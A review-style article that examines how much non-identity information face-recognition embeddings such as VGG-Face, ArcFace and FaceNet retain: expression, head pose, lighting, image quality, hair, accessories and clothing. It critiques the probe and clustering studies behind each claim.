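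On 4,800 AffectNet photographs, accuracy dropped to 29.6% for VGG-Face and 46.8% for people. The object network reached 23.3% and the untrained network 21.6%. VGG-Face exceeded chance by nearly twice as much as the object network did, which agrees with Schwartz and colleagues' results. Turning the photographs upside down reduced all three networks' accuracy to near chance, so simple cues such as overall brightness or texture can't account for the results.

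Zhou and colleagues go further and argue that VGG-Face represents expressions as people do. Both easily confused fear and surprise, and often mistook disgust for anger. Their error patterns had a rank correlation of 0.48 on the posed pictures and 0.27 on AffectNet, while the correlations for the other two networks on AffectNet were close to zero.

The team also blended pairs of expressions, such as happiness and anger, in 201 small steps. People tend to see the faces in such a series as happy up to some point and angry after it, with little in between. The classifier using VGG-Face's units switched similarly, producing an S-shaped curve. The change was more gradual with the other networks.

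Accuracy may explain part of this resemblance. A classifier that barely beats guessing makes nearly random errors, which can't correlate strongly with anyone's. A more accurate classifier will also switch labels near the same point for most faces, which makes the average curve steeper. The experiments establish that expression can be read from VGG-Face's late layers and that identity training strengthens this information, but the claim that the network processes expression in a human-like way is less secure.

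### A failure to separate emotions

*Metric Embedding Sub-discrimination Study* (Furlong, O'Brien and colleagues, 2021), which tested a different recogniser, seems to contradict these findings. It used 128-number embeddings from a network in dlib, a free software library. The network was trained on about three million faces and scores 99.38% on LFW, slightly more than VGG-Face. The researchers tried to separate pictures of one person by emotion, such as happy from sad, and concluded that their method could not do so reliably.

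They did not train a probe. They used K-means, an algorithm that receives no labels and divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point lies close to the centre of its own cluster. More exactly, it looks for the division that minimises

$$\sum_i \|x_i - c_{k(i)}\|^2 ,$$

where $c_{k(i)}$ is the centre of the cluster that contains picture $i$. The researchers asked for two clusters and checked whether these matched the two emotions.

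K-means tends to group pictures by whatever makes them differ most, which may not be emotion. Suppose that lighting moves a person's embeddings by $\pm a$ in one direction and emotion moves them by $\pm b$ in another. Dividing the pictures by lighting leaves an average squared distance of $b^2$ from the centres, and dividing them by emotion leaves $a^2$, so K-means will divide them by lighting if $a > b$. A probe trained on emotion labels could still separate the emotions perfectly.

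Another part of the same study shows this. When the pictures included people with different skin tones, two clusters always split them by skin tone, never by sex. Once the researchers used people of a single skin tone, the clusters matched sex 99.3% of the time. The embeddings had contained information about sex all along, but K-means had split the pictures by a larger difference. Within one person's pictures, the method did separate those with and without thick-framed glasses, which change a face's appearance much more than a frown does.

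Head angle may not be the main cause of the larger difference here, because the software used a detector for frontal faces, which would miss most profiles. Colón and colleagues' results make it an obvious candidate, but ordinary photographs of one person also differ in lighting, age, hair and image quality.

The samples were also tiny, with between four and ten pictures of one person in each of the 18 tests. The only perfect score, for happy against neutral, came from four pictures. There are only seven ways to divide four pictures into two groups, so a random division would be perfect one time in seven. An average of 44% on ten pictures is also weak evidence about whether the embedding contains emotion.

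The average over all 18 tests was 62%. K-means does not label its clusters, so a scorer would normally try both labellings and keep the better one. Under that rule, a random division of ten pictures also scores about 62% on average, so the study's result would be no better than chance. But some of the reported averages are as low as 41%, which is impossible under that rule because the better labelling always scores at least 50%. The paper does not explain how it matched clusters to emotions.

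The method and the small samples are together enough to explain the failure, although the dlib network may also retain less expression than others. A probe trained on labelled expressions and tested on many people would settle whether it does, and Furlong and colleagues suggest that learning from a few labelled examples might help. Their result shows that one person's embeddings do not differ mainly by emotion, which Colón and colleagues also found using a different method.

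### Newer recognisers

Terhörst and colleagues' smile probe showed that ArcFace does not discard expression completely, but the belief that recognisers do so is still common. *Expressively Controllable Talking Face Generation via Identity-Aware AU Conditioning and Neutral-Reference Debiasing* (2026) describes ArcFace as trained "specifically to discard" variation among pictures of one person. The paper uses this to explain why its generated faces had less detail with ArcFace embeddings than with CLIP embeddings, but that comparison did not test for expression.

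A measurement in the same paper helps explain the belief. The paper used ArcFace's cosine similarity to compare generated video frames with a reference picture of the person. The average similarity was 0.82 when the generator started from a neutral picture and 0.81 when it started from an expressive one. Similarity scores alone would show almost no trace of expression, even if a probe could detect it.

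Rubab and colleagues tested ArcFace and newer recognisers, including AdaFace and KPRPE. They mapped each embedding into the format that an image generator expects, generated a face from it, and used CLIP to compare seven attributes of that face, including expression, with those of the original picture. The attributes agreed 76–83% of the time, compared with 58–63% for embeddings that had not been properly matched to the generator. The researchers conclude that the generated face can show the correct expression, but they do not report a separate score for expression, so attributes such as sex and glasses could account for much of the agreement.

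Engineers who build expression recognisers also start from networks trained on identity. *Faces or Models?* (2026) evaluated three current designs, QCS, POSTER++ and NLA, all of which began as face-recognition networks trained on the MS-Celeb-1M dataset. Every version it tested recognised at least 99% of the happy faces in a set of posed pictures. The networks' developers had trained them further on expression labels, so these scores don't measure what the original embeddings contained. They do suggest that identity training prepares a network well for learning expressions.

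### Separate pathways or a shared code?

Psychologists and neuroscientists ran several of these experiments because of an old question about whether the brain processes identity and expression separately. Some patients with brain damage can recognise people but not expressions, and others have the opposite problem. In 1986 Vicki Bruce and Andy Young proposed a model in which separate processes handle the two. In 2000 James Haxby and colleagues proposed a similar division between brain regions. The fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain, would handle lasting features such as identity, and the posterior superior temporal sulcus, on the side, would handle changeable ones such as expression and gaze.

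Schwartz and colleagues list several findings against a strict version of this view, in which the identity pathway discards expression. Activity in the fusiform face area changes when a face's expression changes. Researchers have decoded identity from the superior temporal sulcus, in one study more accurately than from the fusiform area, and damage to the sulcus makes it harder to recognise a person across different expressions. In macaques, one face-selective area carries information about both identity and expression, and its signal for each remains when the other changes.

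Other theories therefore give identity and expression a shared basis. In 2001 Andrew Calder and Andy Young analysed face pictures statistically and found that some components reflected identity, some expression and some both. Their analysis could not handle changes in head angle, but later networks could. In 2015 Bradley Duchaine and Galit Yovel suggested instead that the brain's lower pathway analyses the shape of a face, including the shape of a smile, while the other pathway analyses its movement.

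Networks such as VGG-Face show that a system can learn to identify people without discarding expression, so the need to recognise people is not in itself a reason for the brain to keep the two separate. But these networks can't show how the brain handles them. Decoding expression from a brain region doesn't prove that the region uses it, just as decoding it from a network with a probe doesn't prove that the network uses it. A region specialised for identity might retain some information about expression without using it.

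Some evidence favours a compromise between shared and separate processing of identity and expression. In *Dissociation and hierarchy of human visual pathways for simultaneously coding facial identity*, Ding and Zhang trained a network on both tasks, and it worked best when the early stages were shared and the later ones separate. *Shared neural dynamics of facial expression processing* decoded sex, identity and expression, in that order, from EEG recordings. Angry faces, and to a lesser extent happy ones, strengthened the signals for identity and sex, so the processes appear to interact.

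*Face (e)motion and the third visual pathway* (Puce, 2025) discusses experiments in which Yan and colleagues used computer-generated moving expressions to study a proposed third visual pathway for social perception. VGG-Face processes one still picture at a time, so it can't show whether the brain handles a moving smile separately from the face that makes it.

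## Do they retain head pose, lighting and image quality?

Face-recognition networks retain information about head pose, lighting and image quality. Linear probes on several networks can estimate how far a head is turned to within about 6 to 9 degrees, and can usually distinguish a spotlight from even lighting and a photograph from a video frame. VGG-Face's embedding also encodes head pose, but a linear probe estimates it less precisely.

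Researchers describe head pose with three angles. Yaw changes when someone shakes their head, pitch when they nod, and roll when they tilt an ear towards a shoulder.

### Head angle in ordinary pictures

In *Face and Image Representation in Deep CNN Features* (2017), Parde, Castillo and colleagues tested two face-recognition networks, with embeddings of 320 and 512 numbers. Both had learned to identify people from CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of about 490,000 pictures. The test set had 24,502 photographs and video frames of 500 people, in a wide range of poses. HyperFace, a separate network that estimates head angles, supplied the labels for yaw and pitch.

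The researchers trained linear probes on 18,000 randomly chosen embeddings, tested them on the other 6,502, and repeated this 20 times. The probes' yaw estimates were off by an average of 8.06 degrees for the smaller embedding and 8.59 for the larger. Both recognisers flip left-facing pictures before processing them, so the probes had to estimate only how far the head was turned, not which way. For pitch, the probes judged whether the face was within 8 degrees of level, and were right 77.0% of the time for the smaller embedding and 71.5% for the larger. They correctly distinguished photographs from video frames 87.1% and 93.3% of the time, respectively. The researchers treated this as a rough measure of image quality, because the photographs were often sharper or better lit.

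These scores are hard to interpret because the paper gives no baselines. Most faces in the set were close to level, so always answering "level" would be right more than half the time, and 71.5% may be only a small improvement on that. The random split also put the same people in the training and test data, so familiar faces could have raised the probes' scores.

### Scanned heads under two lights

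Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) avoided both problems in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, which later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They rendered laser scans of 70 men's and 70 women's heads from five angles (0, 20, 30, 45 and 60 degrees), under both even light and a spotlight. Every head appeared in all ten conditions, giving 1,400 pictures. The main network was a ResNet-101 trained on 5.7 million ordinary pictures of 58,020 people.

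Linear probes tested on new heads estimated the viewing angle with an average error of 6.34 degrees, compared with 17 degrees for always guessing the middle value of 30 degrees. The probes identified the lighting correctly 95.21% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A smaller network trained on CASIA-WebFace gave similar results, with an error of 7.28 degrees for angle and 97.44% accuracy for lighting.

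The team then drew a two-dimensional map that places similar embeddings near each other. Each person's pictures formed a separate cluster. Within each cluster, the evenly lit pictures formed one group and the spotlit pictures another, and each group was ordered by viewing angle. A network can recognise people while keeping information about lighting and viewing angle because a spotlit side view of a woman is still closer to her other pictures than to anyone else's.

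Hill and colleagues made the faces more alike by blending each head with the average head. When heads kept only 25% of what made them distinctive, many clusters contained several people, but the images in each of those mixed clusters shared the same viewing angle, lighting condition and sex. The AUC for telling whether two pictures showed the same person fell from 1.000 to 0.735. So viewpoint and lighting affect the distances between embeddings even for the original faces, but differences between people normally outweigh them.

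### How much of the embedding concerns pose?

Two of the same groups later measured how a similar network's 512 numbers divide between identity and viewpoint. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020), Parde, Hill and colleagues used 22,357 ordinary pictures of 3,531 people. A linear probe estimated yaw to within 7.35 degrees for people absent from its training data, so the earlier result did not depend on testing the probe with people it was trained on.

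The probe needed many of the numbers at once to predict yaw. With a random 32 of the 512, it did no better than chance, whereas 16 were enough to match identities with an AUC of 0.95. On average, identity accounted for 69.1% of the variation in each number and viewpoint for only 0.2%. The identity figure is somewhat inflated, because with about six pictures per person even random numbers would give roughly 16%, but it is still far larger than the viewpoint figure.

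Parde and colleagues also re-expressed the embeddings along new axes, ordered by how much the embeddings vary along each one. Identity information lay mainly in the first 150 axes and viewpoint information mainly beyond the 200th, in axes that contribute little to the distance between two embeddings. *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that find directions for pose, lighting and expression in the embeddings of newer recognisers, shift embeddings along them, and turn the results back into pictures as a check.

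Training on identity removes some information about pose. In *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?* (2019), Dhar, Bansal and colleagues tested a ResNet-101 at several points during training. The error of a linear yaw probe on its final layer rose from 9.40 degrees after 25,000 training steps to 11.27 after 100,000 and 11.65 after 200,000. In the finished network, a probe on an earlier layer had an error of 8.64 degrees, even though it used only 42 of that layer's 2,048 feature maps. In Schwartz and colleagues' much weaker recogniser, by contrast, expression was easier to decode from later layers.

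### Head pose in VGG-Face

Wiles and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict all three angles from VGG-Face's 4,096 numbers on AFLW, a collection of ordinary photographs labelled with head pose. They compared this probe with the same kind of probe on their own video network and with KEPLER, a network trained on pose labels. The table gives average errors on 1,000 test pictures.

| Method | Roll | Pitch | Yaw | Average |
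|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 8.24° | 8.36° | 18.35° | 11.65° |
| Video network | 5.14° | 7.13° | 10.70° | 7.65° |
| KEPLER | 8.75° | 5.85° | 6.45° | 7.02° |

VGG-Face did slightly better than KEPLER on roll, but its yaw error was nearly three times as large. An error of 18 degrees is too large to measure a small turn of the head, but it is usually small enough to tell a frontal view from a full profile. The paper gives no score for always guessing the average angle, so these results only show how VGG-Face compares with other methods. They also can't be compared directly with the 8-degree errors from 2017, because Wiles and colleagues don't report flipping left-facing pictures, so their probe may have had to tell left from right.

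By this measure, VGG-Face retains expression better than pose. It beat the video network on all eight expressions but lost to it on all three head angles. It was also worse at locating facial points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. On 300-W, a set of difficult photographs, its average error was 11.16% of the distance between the eyes, compared with 5.71% for the video network.

Distances between embeddings suggest the reverse. Colón and colleagues found that pictures of one person group more by head angle than by expression. Both results can be true, because a linear probe for yaw works well only if turning the head shifts everyone's embedding in a similar direction. If the shift is large but its direction differs from person to person, each person's embeddings will group by angle and the probe will still predict yaw poorly.

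There is some evidence that viewpoint affects some people's embeddings more than others'. Parde and colleagues (2017) took 38 people with at least 20 frontal and 20 profile pictures each, and tested which of the 320 numbers in an embedding differed between the two views. No number varied with viewpoint consistently across people. For George W. Bush, 2.5% of the numbers differed reliably, compared with more than half for another person. The seven people whose embeddings changed least with viewpoint were easier for the network to recognise.

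### Why pose is hard to discard

A smile changes the shape of the mouth and cheeks but leaves most of the face in view, whereas turning the head changes which parts are visible. A full profile hides one eye and one cheek and reveals the outline of the nose and chin, which a frontal picture shows poorly. The network must therefore identify the same person from different parts of the face.

Two pictures of the same person need only have embeddings close enough to match, so the network can use the features visible in each view and let the embeddings differ. Suppose a woman's widely spaced eyes help to distinguish her in frontal pictures. The network can't measure that spacing in profile. It could give a frontal and a profile picture of her the same embedding by ignoring eye spacing, but then it would be worse at telling frontal faces apart. It could also estimate the spacing from the visible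 half of her face, but the estimate would be uncertain.

Lighting is easier to compensate for when it only brightens or darkens the whole picture, because the same features remain visible. A strong spotlight is harder because it can hide part of the face in shadow. Leroy and colleagues found that three networks were most invariant to contrast and illumination and least invariant to head angle and age. Their measure considers only the direction in which an embedding moves, not how far it moves.

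### Facial points and colours

Li and colleagues tested for pose and lighting less directly. Using the same CelebA pictures as in their tests of smiles, hats and glasses, they trained multilayer probes to predict the positions of 68 facial points. They also trained small probes to predict a colour histogram, which records how many pixels fall into each of ten brightness ranges for red, green and blue. They measured the facial-point error as a percentage of the distance between the eyes. They measured the histogram error with the earth mover's distance, which reflects how much of the predicted histogram would have to shift, and how far, to match the real one.

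| Prediction from | Facial-point error | Histogram error |
|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 embedding | 9.3% | 2.68 |
| ArcFace embedding | 7.3% | 2.45 |
| The picture itself | 8.2% | 0 |
| Always the average | 11% | 2.97 |

The probes are only modestly better than guessing each point's average position. If the eyes are 60 pixels apart, that guess is off by about 6.6 pixels, the VGGFace2 probe by 5.6 and the ArcFace probe by 4.4. The average is a fairly good guess because the team aligned the faces before cropping them. For histograms, the probes reduced the error by only 10% and 18%.

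The ArcFace probe even located the points more accurately than the network that took the picture as input, but that network had only five convolutional layers, and a better one could presumably have been more accurate.

Facial points also depend on face shape and expression, so a probe could improve on the average by learning that someone has a long face or is smiling. In the examples Li and colleagues show, the predicted points do follow the direction of the head, which is more specific evidence of pose than the average error. The histogram results are harder to attribute, because skin, hair, lighting and background all affect a picture's colours. They show that embeddings carry some information about overall colour, but Hill and colleagues' balanced pictures are much stronger evidence about lighting.

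ArcFace did better than VGGFace2 on both of these tests but worse on smiles, hats and glasses, so a network that retains less of one non-identity attribute may retain more of another.

### Image quality and the length of an embedding

Image quality shows up in the length of an embedding before software scales that length to 1. This length is the embedding's distance from the origin, the point where every number is zero. In their 2017 study, Parde and colleagues looked at the 129 pictures closest to the origin and found extreme poses, blur, distortion, covered faces and some pictures with no identifiable face. Samples from farther out looked progressively better. *Face Representations in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a poster by Parde, Castillo and colleagues on the same work, describes the outermost pictures as frontal and well lit, with little covering the face. The team judged quality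 by eye and did not report a correlation.

Ranjan, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *Crystal Loss and Quality Pooling for Unconstrained Face Verification and Recognition*, trace the pattern to softmax training. Leaving aside the offset $b_j$, the score for person $j$ is

$$W_j\cdot x = \|W_j\|\,\|x\|\cos\theta_j ,$$

so doubling the length of an embedding $x$ doubles every score. For a clear picture with scores of 5 for the right person and 2 for the only other candidate, doubling the length reduces the loss from 0.05 to 0.002. For a blurry picture with those scores swapped, doubling the length raises the loss from 3.05 to 6.00, while halving it lowers the loss to 1.70. Training thus rewards long embeddings for pictures that the network can identify and short ones for pictures that it is likely to get wrong.

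Ranjan and colleagues tested this link by sorting groups of pictures into three sets according to the length of their embeddings (under 90, 90 to 150, and over 150). Matching was worst when both embeddings were short and best when both were long. The comparison used cosine similarity, which ignores length, so short embeddings must also have pointed in less reliable directions. They then proposed fixing the length during training, so that a network could no longer reduce its loss by lengthening the embeddings of easy pictures.

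VGG-Face was also trained with softmax, so its raw embeddings may show the same pattern, although these experiments used other networks. Cosine matching would ignore an embedding's length, but a regression on the 4,096 raw values could use it.

The length of an embedding is an imperfect guide to how useful a picture is for recognition. *FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) compared length with three automatic estimates of usefulness in AdaFace, a network whose training uses embedding length as a sign of visual quality. Among the least useful pictures, longer embeddings went with greater usefulness, but among the more useful ones, shorter embeddings did. Visual quality was also a poor guide. When the researchers discarded the pictures that a standard image-quality program rated worst, AdaFace missed more true matches among the rest.

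## Do they retain hair, glasses, hats and clothing?

A network can encode hair or clothing only if the crop includes it, so the crop matters more for these features than for smiles or head angle. Probes on embeddings of CelebA pictures can detect grey hair, beards, glasses and hats with a balanced accuracy above 90%, but the evidence on clothing is far weaker.

### What the crop includes

*Investigating Nuisance Factors in Face Recognition with DCNN Representation* (Ferrari, Lisanti and colleagues, 2017) tested the released VGG-Face network with two kinds of crop. The tight crop ran from the chin to just above the eyebrows, roughly the box that most face detectors return. The loose crop was 15% larger and included the whole head and some neck and background. On IJB-A, a difficult set of photographs and video frames of 500 people, VGG-Face's top match was the right person 91.0% of the time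 with loose crops and 89.4% with tight ones. That difference is barely larger than the variation between the ten parts of the test.

The researchers also trained AlexNet on the pictures collected for VGG-Face. It reached 88.6% with loose crops throughout and 75.0% with tight ones. Hair may account for part of this difference, but the tight crop also cuts off the forehead. VGG-Face reached 74.3% when shown only the upper part of a loose crop and 70.0% when shown only the lower part, although both parts included the eyes. The researchers credit the eyebrows and forehead, but the upper part also contains most of the hair. *Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (2017) reports a gap of about 10 points between whole-head and face-only crops, and attributes it to hair and background.

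ArcFace's standard alignment puts the mouth about four fifths of the way down the crop, so the crop usually ends near the chin. A fringe and the hair beside the temples often remain, but most of the neck and clothing is cut off. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) argues that with such close crops the background doesn't significantly affect recognition. That argument doesn't apply to VGG-Face when researchers give it loose crops.

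The face also fills a different share of the picture in photographs of women and men. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) used software to mark the face in each picture, leaving out hair, hats, necks and clothes. In MORPH, a collection of police photographs, pictures in which the face filled about 25–45% of the area were more often of women, and those in which it filled 45–70% were more often of men. The paper attributes this to hairstyles and differences in head size and shape. A network could therefore learn something about a person's sex from how much hair surrounds the face.

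The surroundings of a face can also help to identify someone. Li and colleagues cite an early experiment by Kumar and colleagues that tested people rather than networks. Online workers judged whether two LFW pictures showed the same person. Their combined answers were right 99.20% of the time with full pictures, 97.53% when they saw little except the face, and 94.27% when a black patch hid the face, compared with 50% for guessing.

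The pictures with hidden faces still showed hair, parts of the ears and chin, and everything around the head, including any visible clothing. Some pictures of the same person also shared a background. Loosely cropped web photographs would give a network similar clues during training, but the experiment can't show whether VGG-Face learned to use any of them.

### A test of 113 attributes

Terhörst and colleagues ran the widest search for such attributes, using the 40 labels in CelebA and 73 in LFW. Some of these 113 labels overlap. For example, both datasets label baldness and eyeglasses. The LFW labels were scores from an earlier classifier rather than human judgements. The team checked sample pictures by hand and discarded the 51.7% of labels whose scores were not clearly high or low, so the remaining cases were probably easier than average.

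They trained one large probe for each embedding and dataset. Its first layer of 512 units served all the attributes, and each attribute then had its own branch with another 512 units and an output. During training, a technique called dropout switched off a random half of the units at each step. The researchers left dropout on during testing and ran every embedding through the probe 100 times, which gave 100 slightly different probabilities, $x_1$ to $x_{100}$, for the predicted answer. They then calculated how reliable the prediction was:

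$$r = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}x_i-\frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}|x_i-x_j| ,\qquad m=100 .$$

The reliability is half the average probability minus half the average disagreement between runs. If all 100 runs give 0.9, the reliability is 0.45. If half give 1.0 and half give 0.8, the average is still 0.9, but the reliability falls to 0.40.

Terhörst and colleagues tested each attribute at two levels of difficulty. The hard level included every picture, while the easy level included only the half with the most reliable predictions for that attribute. They called an attribute easily predictable if balanced accuracy exceeded 90% at the hard level, predictable if it did so only at the easy level, and hardly predictable otherwise. They found 39 attributes easily predictable, 35 predictable and 39 hardly predictable.

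The table shows balanced accuracy for CelebA attributes that involve hair, accessories or clothing. Guessing would score 50%.

| Attribute | FaceNet, all pictures | ArcFace, all pictures | FaceNet, most reliable half | ArcFace, most reliable half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 95.7% | 94.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fringe | 91.7% | 89.3% | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Wavy hair | 74.4% | 76.6% | 86.4% | 89.4% |
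| Grey hair | 93.0% | 91.1% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Blond hair | 91.9% | 90.1% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| Brown hair | 76.5% | 75.9% | 90.1% | 88.3% |
| No beard | 92.1% | 90.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Hat | 95.4% | 92.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Earrings | 79.2% | 77.0% | 94.8% | 91.6% |
| Necklace | 71.8% | 71.4% | 86.9% | 84.2% |
| Necktie | 83.7% | 82.1% | 98.5% | 98.0% |

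The probes did worse on several features of the face itself. With FaceNet, balanced accuracy was 77.4% for a big nose, 71.7% for a pointy nose, 66.5% for narrow eyes and 63.4% for an oval face. This surprised Terhörst and colleagues, who expected recognition training to favour lasting features over hats and hairstyles. But people disagree more about what counts as a big nose than about whether someone is wearing a hat, and inconsistent labels lower a probe's score. The lower scores therefore don't prove that an embedding holds less information about noses than about hats.

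The class totals describe FaceNet better than ArcFace, because the team assigned each attribute to a single class even when the two embeddings gave different results. A fringe counts as easily predictable although ArcFace scored below 90%. Hats in LFW count as predictable because FaceNet scored 87.2% on all pictures and 96.9% on the most reliable half. On the same two sets, ArcFace's score fell from 67.9% to 53.8%, probably because nearly all its most confident predictions were "no hat".

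In a 2021 journal version, the same group tested 73 attributes on three embeddings. Hair colours, hairstyles, beards and accessories were again easy to predict, so the result depends less on the original two networks.

### Why did FaceNet reveal more than ArcFace?

Terhörst and colleagues attribute the difference to ArcFace's angular margin. They think the margin distorts the embedding space in a less regular way, which makes the pattern for an attribute such as blond hair more complex, so a probe needs more examples to learn it.

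The results on the two datasets fit this explanation. On CelebA, with about 140,000 training pictures, FaceNet's lead for hair was mostly 1 to 3 points, and ArcFace did slightly better on straight and wavy hair. The gap was much larger on LFW, which had only about 9,000 training pictures before the team removed doubtful labels. FaceNet scored 95.2% for blond hair and 91.7% for earrings, compared with 71.7% and 73.3% for ArcFace. ArcFace's CelebA results show that its embedding does contain information about blond hair, so its low score on LFW probably reflects a shortage of training examples.

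However, ArcFace and FaceNet differed in more than the margin. The ArcFace embedding was four times as long, so its probe had more weights to fit from the same few pictures. The networks also had different architectures and received differently prepared crops. Training the same network with and without a margin, on the same crops, would show how much the margin matters.

### Hair and beards

A hairstyle or beard often stays the same across many of a person's pictures, so it can help a network identify that person, especially when most of the pictures come from a short period. *The Good, the Better, and the Best* treats hair as an attribute that may be tied to identity within a particular dataset, and hats and earrings as variable or misleading.

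Face recognisers often make more errors on women than on men. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) found that facial hair makes men look more different from one another. When they balanced the test pictures for how much of the face hair covered, most of the gap disappeared for both recognisers they tested. Hair therefore affects matching, partly by hiding some of the face, as well as what a probe can extract.

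Hair colour seems to matter less for matching. *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (2021) found that FaceNet and ArcFace recognised people with grey hair better than others, and people with black hair worse. But hair colour correlates with age and ethnicity, so these differences don't show that the networks rely on the colour itself.

*CounterFace* (2024) changes attributes on synthetic faces and counts how often a recogniser then fails to match the person. For FaceNet, new hair colours, pigtails, headbands and scarves caused few or no failures. Yet Terhörst and colleagues' probe detected blond hair from FaceNet embeddings with 91.9% balanced accuracy. A probe can therefore detect hair colour easily, but changing it rarely moves an embedding far enough to break a match.

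The ArcFace variant was the most sensitive of the six systems in *CounterFace*, even to changes at the edge of the face. It had been the harder of the two embeddings to probe in Terhörst and colleagues' test, so a low probe score doesn't imply that an attribute has little effect on matching. All six systems had trouble with thick beards on East Asian men. AdaFace failed to match 32.43% of these pictures and Amazon's system 24.00%, although both were otherwise among the most robust. Adding a thick beard to a synthetic face may also change the shape of its jaw, which could account for some of the failures.

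Furlong and colleagues' clustering method failed to separate emotions, but it mostly separated bearded from beardless pictures of the same man. In three tests, each with five pictures of either kind, its average accuracy was 95.8%, and two of the three divisions were perfect. A random split would rarely be perfect, because there are 511 ways to split ten pictures into two groups. Since each test used only one man, differences in sex or ethnicity can't explain the result. His age might explain it, if he grew the beard late in life, and so might lighting, because the researchers picked the pictures from the internet by hand. They used the dlib network, whose training data included the pictures collected for VGG-Face.

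Evidence on hairstyles within one person's pictures is harder to interpret. In *Mixed-Modality Dual Face-Hair Retrieval*, Bui-Huynh, Lam and colleagues (2026) used ArcFace similarity to find the closest match to each of 1,725 pictures. The closest picture showed the same person with the same hairstyle in 84.0% of cases. This rose to 87.5% after they trained a small network on the frozen embeddings to bring pictures with the same hairstyle together.

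Without a chance level for comparison, the 84.0% success rate can't establish Bui-Huynh and colleagues' claim that ArcFace is largely invariant to hairstyle. If four fifths of a person's other pictures had the same hairstyle, an embedding that ignored hair would succeed about 80% of the time. If only a fifth did, 84.0% would be strong evidence that ArcFace encodes hairstyle. Pictures with the same hairstyle may also come from the same day, and the shared lighting and make-up could raise the success rate. The gain from the extra network suggests that the embeddings contain at least some hairstyle information that plain similarity doesn't reveal.

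### Glasses and hats

Embeddings retain information about glasses and hats, even though most people put them on and take them off, which makes them less reliable clues to identity than a beard. On CelebA, Terhörst and colleagues' FaceNet probe scored higher for glasses than for any hair attribute, and Li and colleagues' probe on a VGGFace2 network made 95% fewer errors than the baseline for glasses and 70% fewer for hats.

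These scores might partly reflect the kind of person who wears glasses or hats, but Furlong and colleagues' tests on single individuals make this less of a concern for glasses. Their method separated pictures with and without thick frames 97.2% of the time on average, and two of the three divisions were perfect. For thin frames the average was only 75.3%, and one test scored 48.0%. This is weak evidence, since random splits can average about 62%. Thick frames cover more of the face and evidently change the embedding more.

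An accessory's position also affects recognition. In *CounterFace*, sunglasses and face masks caused problems for all six systems, while headbands and scarves had almost no effect on most of them. Clear glasses caused few problems for the commercial and newer open systems, although probes easily detect the glasses.

### Jewellery and clothing

Researchers have little direct evidence about clothing. CelebA and LFW have labels for hats, neckties and necklaces, but none for shirts, collars or coats, so Terhörst and colleagues could not test for those. Li and colleagues report that pictures rebuilt from embeddings reproduced clothing "to some extent", but they didn't train a probe to predict what people were wearing.

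As with lipstick, the scores for neckties and necklaces may partly reflect a person's sex, which both probes identified with more than 98% balanced accuracy. Take 1,000 pictures in roughly CelebA's proportions: 420 of men and 580 of women, with 70 neckties, all on men. A classifier that reports a tie on every man finds all 70. It is also right about the 580 women but wrong about the 350 men without ties, so it is right about 62% of the pictures that show no tie. Its balanced accuracy is

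$$\frac{100\% + 62\%}{2} = 81\% ,$$

only slightly below the 83.7% and 82.1% that the FaceNet and ArcFace probes achieved. Age could close the remaining gap if older men wear ties more often.

The same calculation gives even less evidence that the networks encode necklaces. If 120 of the 1,000 pictures show a necklace, all on women, a classifier that labels every woman as wearing one scores 74%, which is higher than either probe. For earrings, with 190 pairs, the same approach scores 76%, compared with 79.2% for FaceNet and 77.0% for ArcFace.

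These calculations show that sex could account for most of the scores, but not that it did. Most of the men aren't wearing a tie, so a classifier that knew only a person's sex and always gave the more probable answer would say "no tie" for everyone and score 50%. Giving rare answers extra weight during training would have changed the probe's threshold for reporting a tie, but Terhörst and colleagues don't say whether they did this. The probe may have detected some ties, or combined sex and age with other signs of a formal portrait, such as even lighting or a neat haircut. The high scores on the most reliable half don't settle this either, since that half could consist mainly of women without ties and a few men who were especially likely to wear one.

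ArcFace's crop ends near the chin and shows little of a tie, yet the ArcFace probe scored within 2 points of the FaceNet probe. This makes the indirect explanation more plausible.

Terhörst, Li, Furlong and their colleagues all tested networks other than VGG-Face. VGG-Face could behave differently, because a loose crop often includes a collar or neckline. Wang and Kosinski's heat maps for women's pictures highlighted the hair and neckline, which suggests that a classifier built on VGG-Face can respond to those regions.

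## Why does training for identity leave other information in place?

A network can recognise faces without erasing information about smiles or head angles, so training for identity puts little pressure on it to remove that information completely. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. One woman's unsmiling pictures lie at (0, 0) and another's at (10, 0), and a smile adds 0.5 to the second number for either woman. A recogniser can identify the woman in every picture by checking whether the first number is above or below 5, and a probe can tell whether she is smiling by checking whether the second number exceeds 0.25.

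Suppose that blur and other details add random noise to each number, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The probe's threshold is 2.5 standard deviations from both the smiling and the unsmiling pictures, so the probe is right about 99.4% of the time. The recogniser's boundary is 50 standard deviations away, so the recogniser almost never fails.

In this example, a smile moves an embedding by a twentieth of the distance between the women. If each woman smiles in half of her pictures, smiling accounts for about 0.25% of the variation on the map. The network is nearly invariant to smiles as measured by distance, but a very simple probe can still detect them.

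### What each loss rewards

In softmax training, the loss depends on an embedding only through the probabilities that the final layer computes from it. Moving an embedding along a direction $u$ changes person $j$'s score in proportion to $W_j\cdot u$, where $W_j$ is the final layer's weight vector for that person. If every person's score changes by the same amount, the probabilities and the loss stay the same.

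VGG-Face's embedding has 4,096 dimensions, but the differences between the weights for its 2,622 people span at most 2,621. At least 1,475 independent directions therefore have no effect on the probabilities the network assigns to those people, so moving an embedding along them doesn't change the classification loss. That movement still affects the result when software later compares two embeddings by cosine similarity. These directions could hold information about smiles, though this arithmetic doesn't prove that they do.

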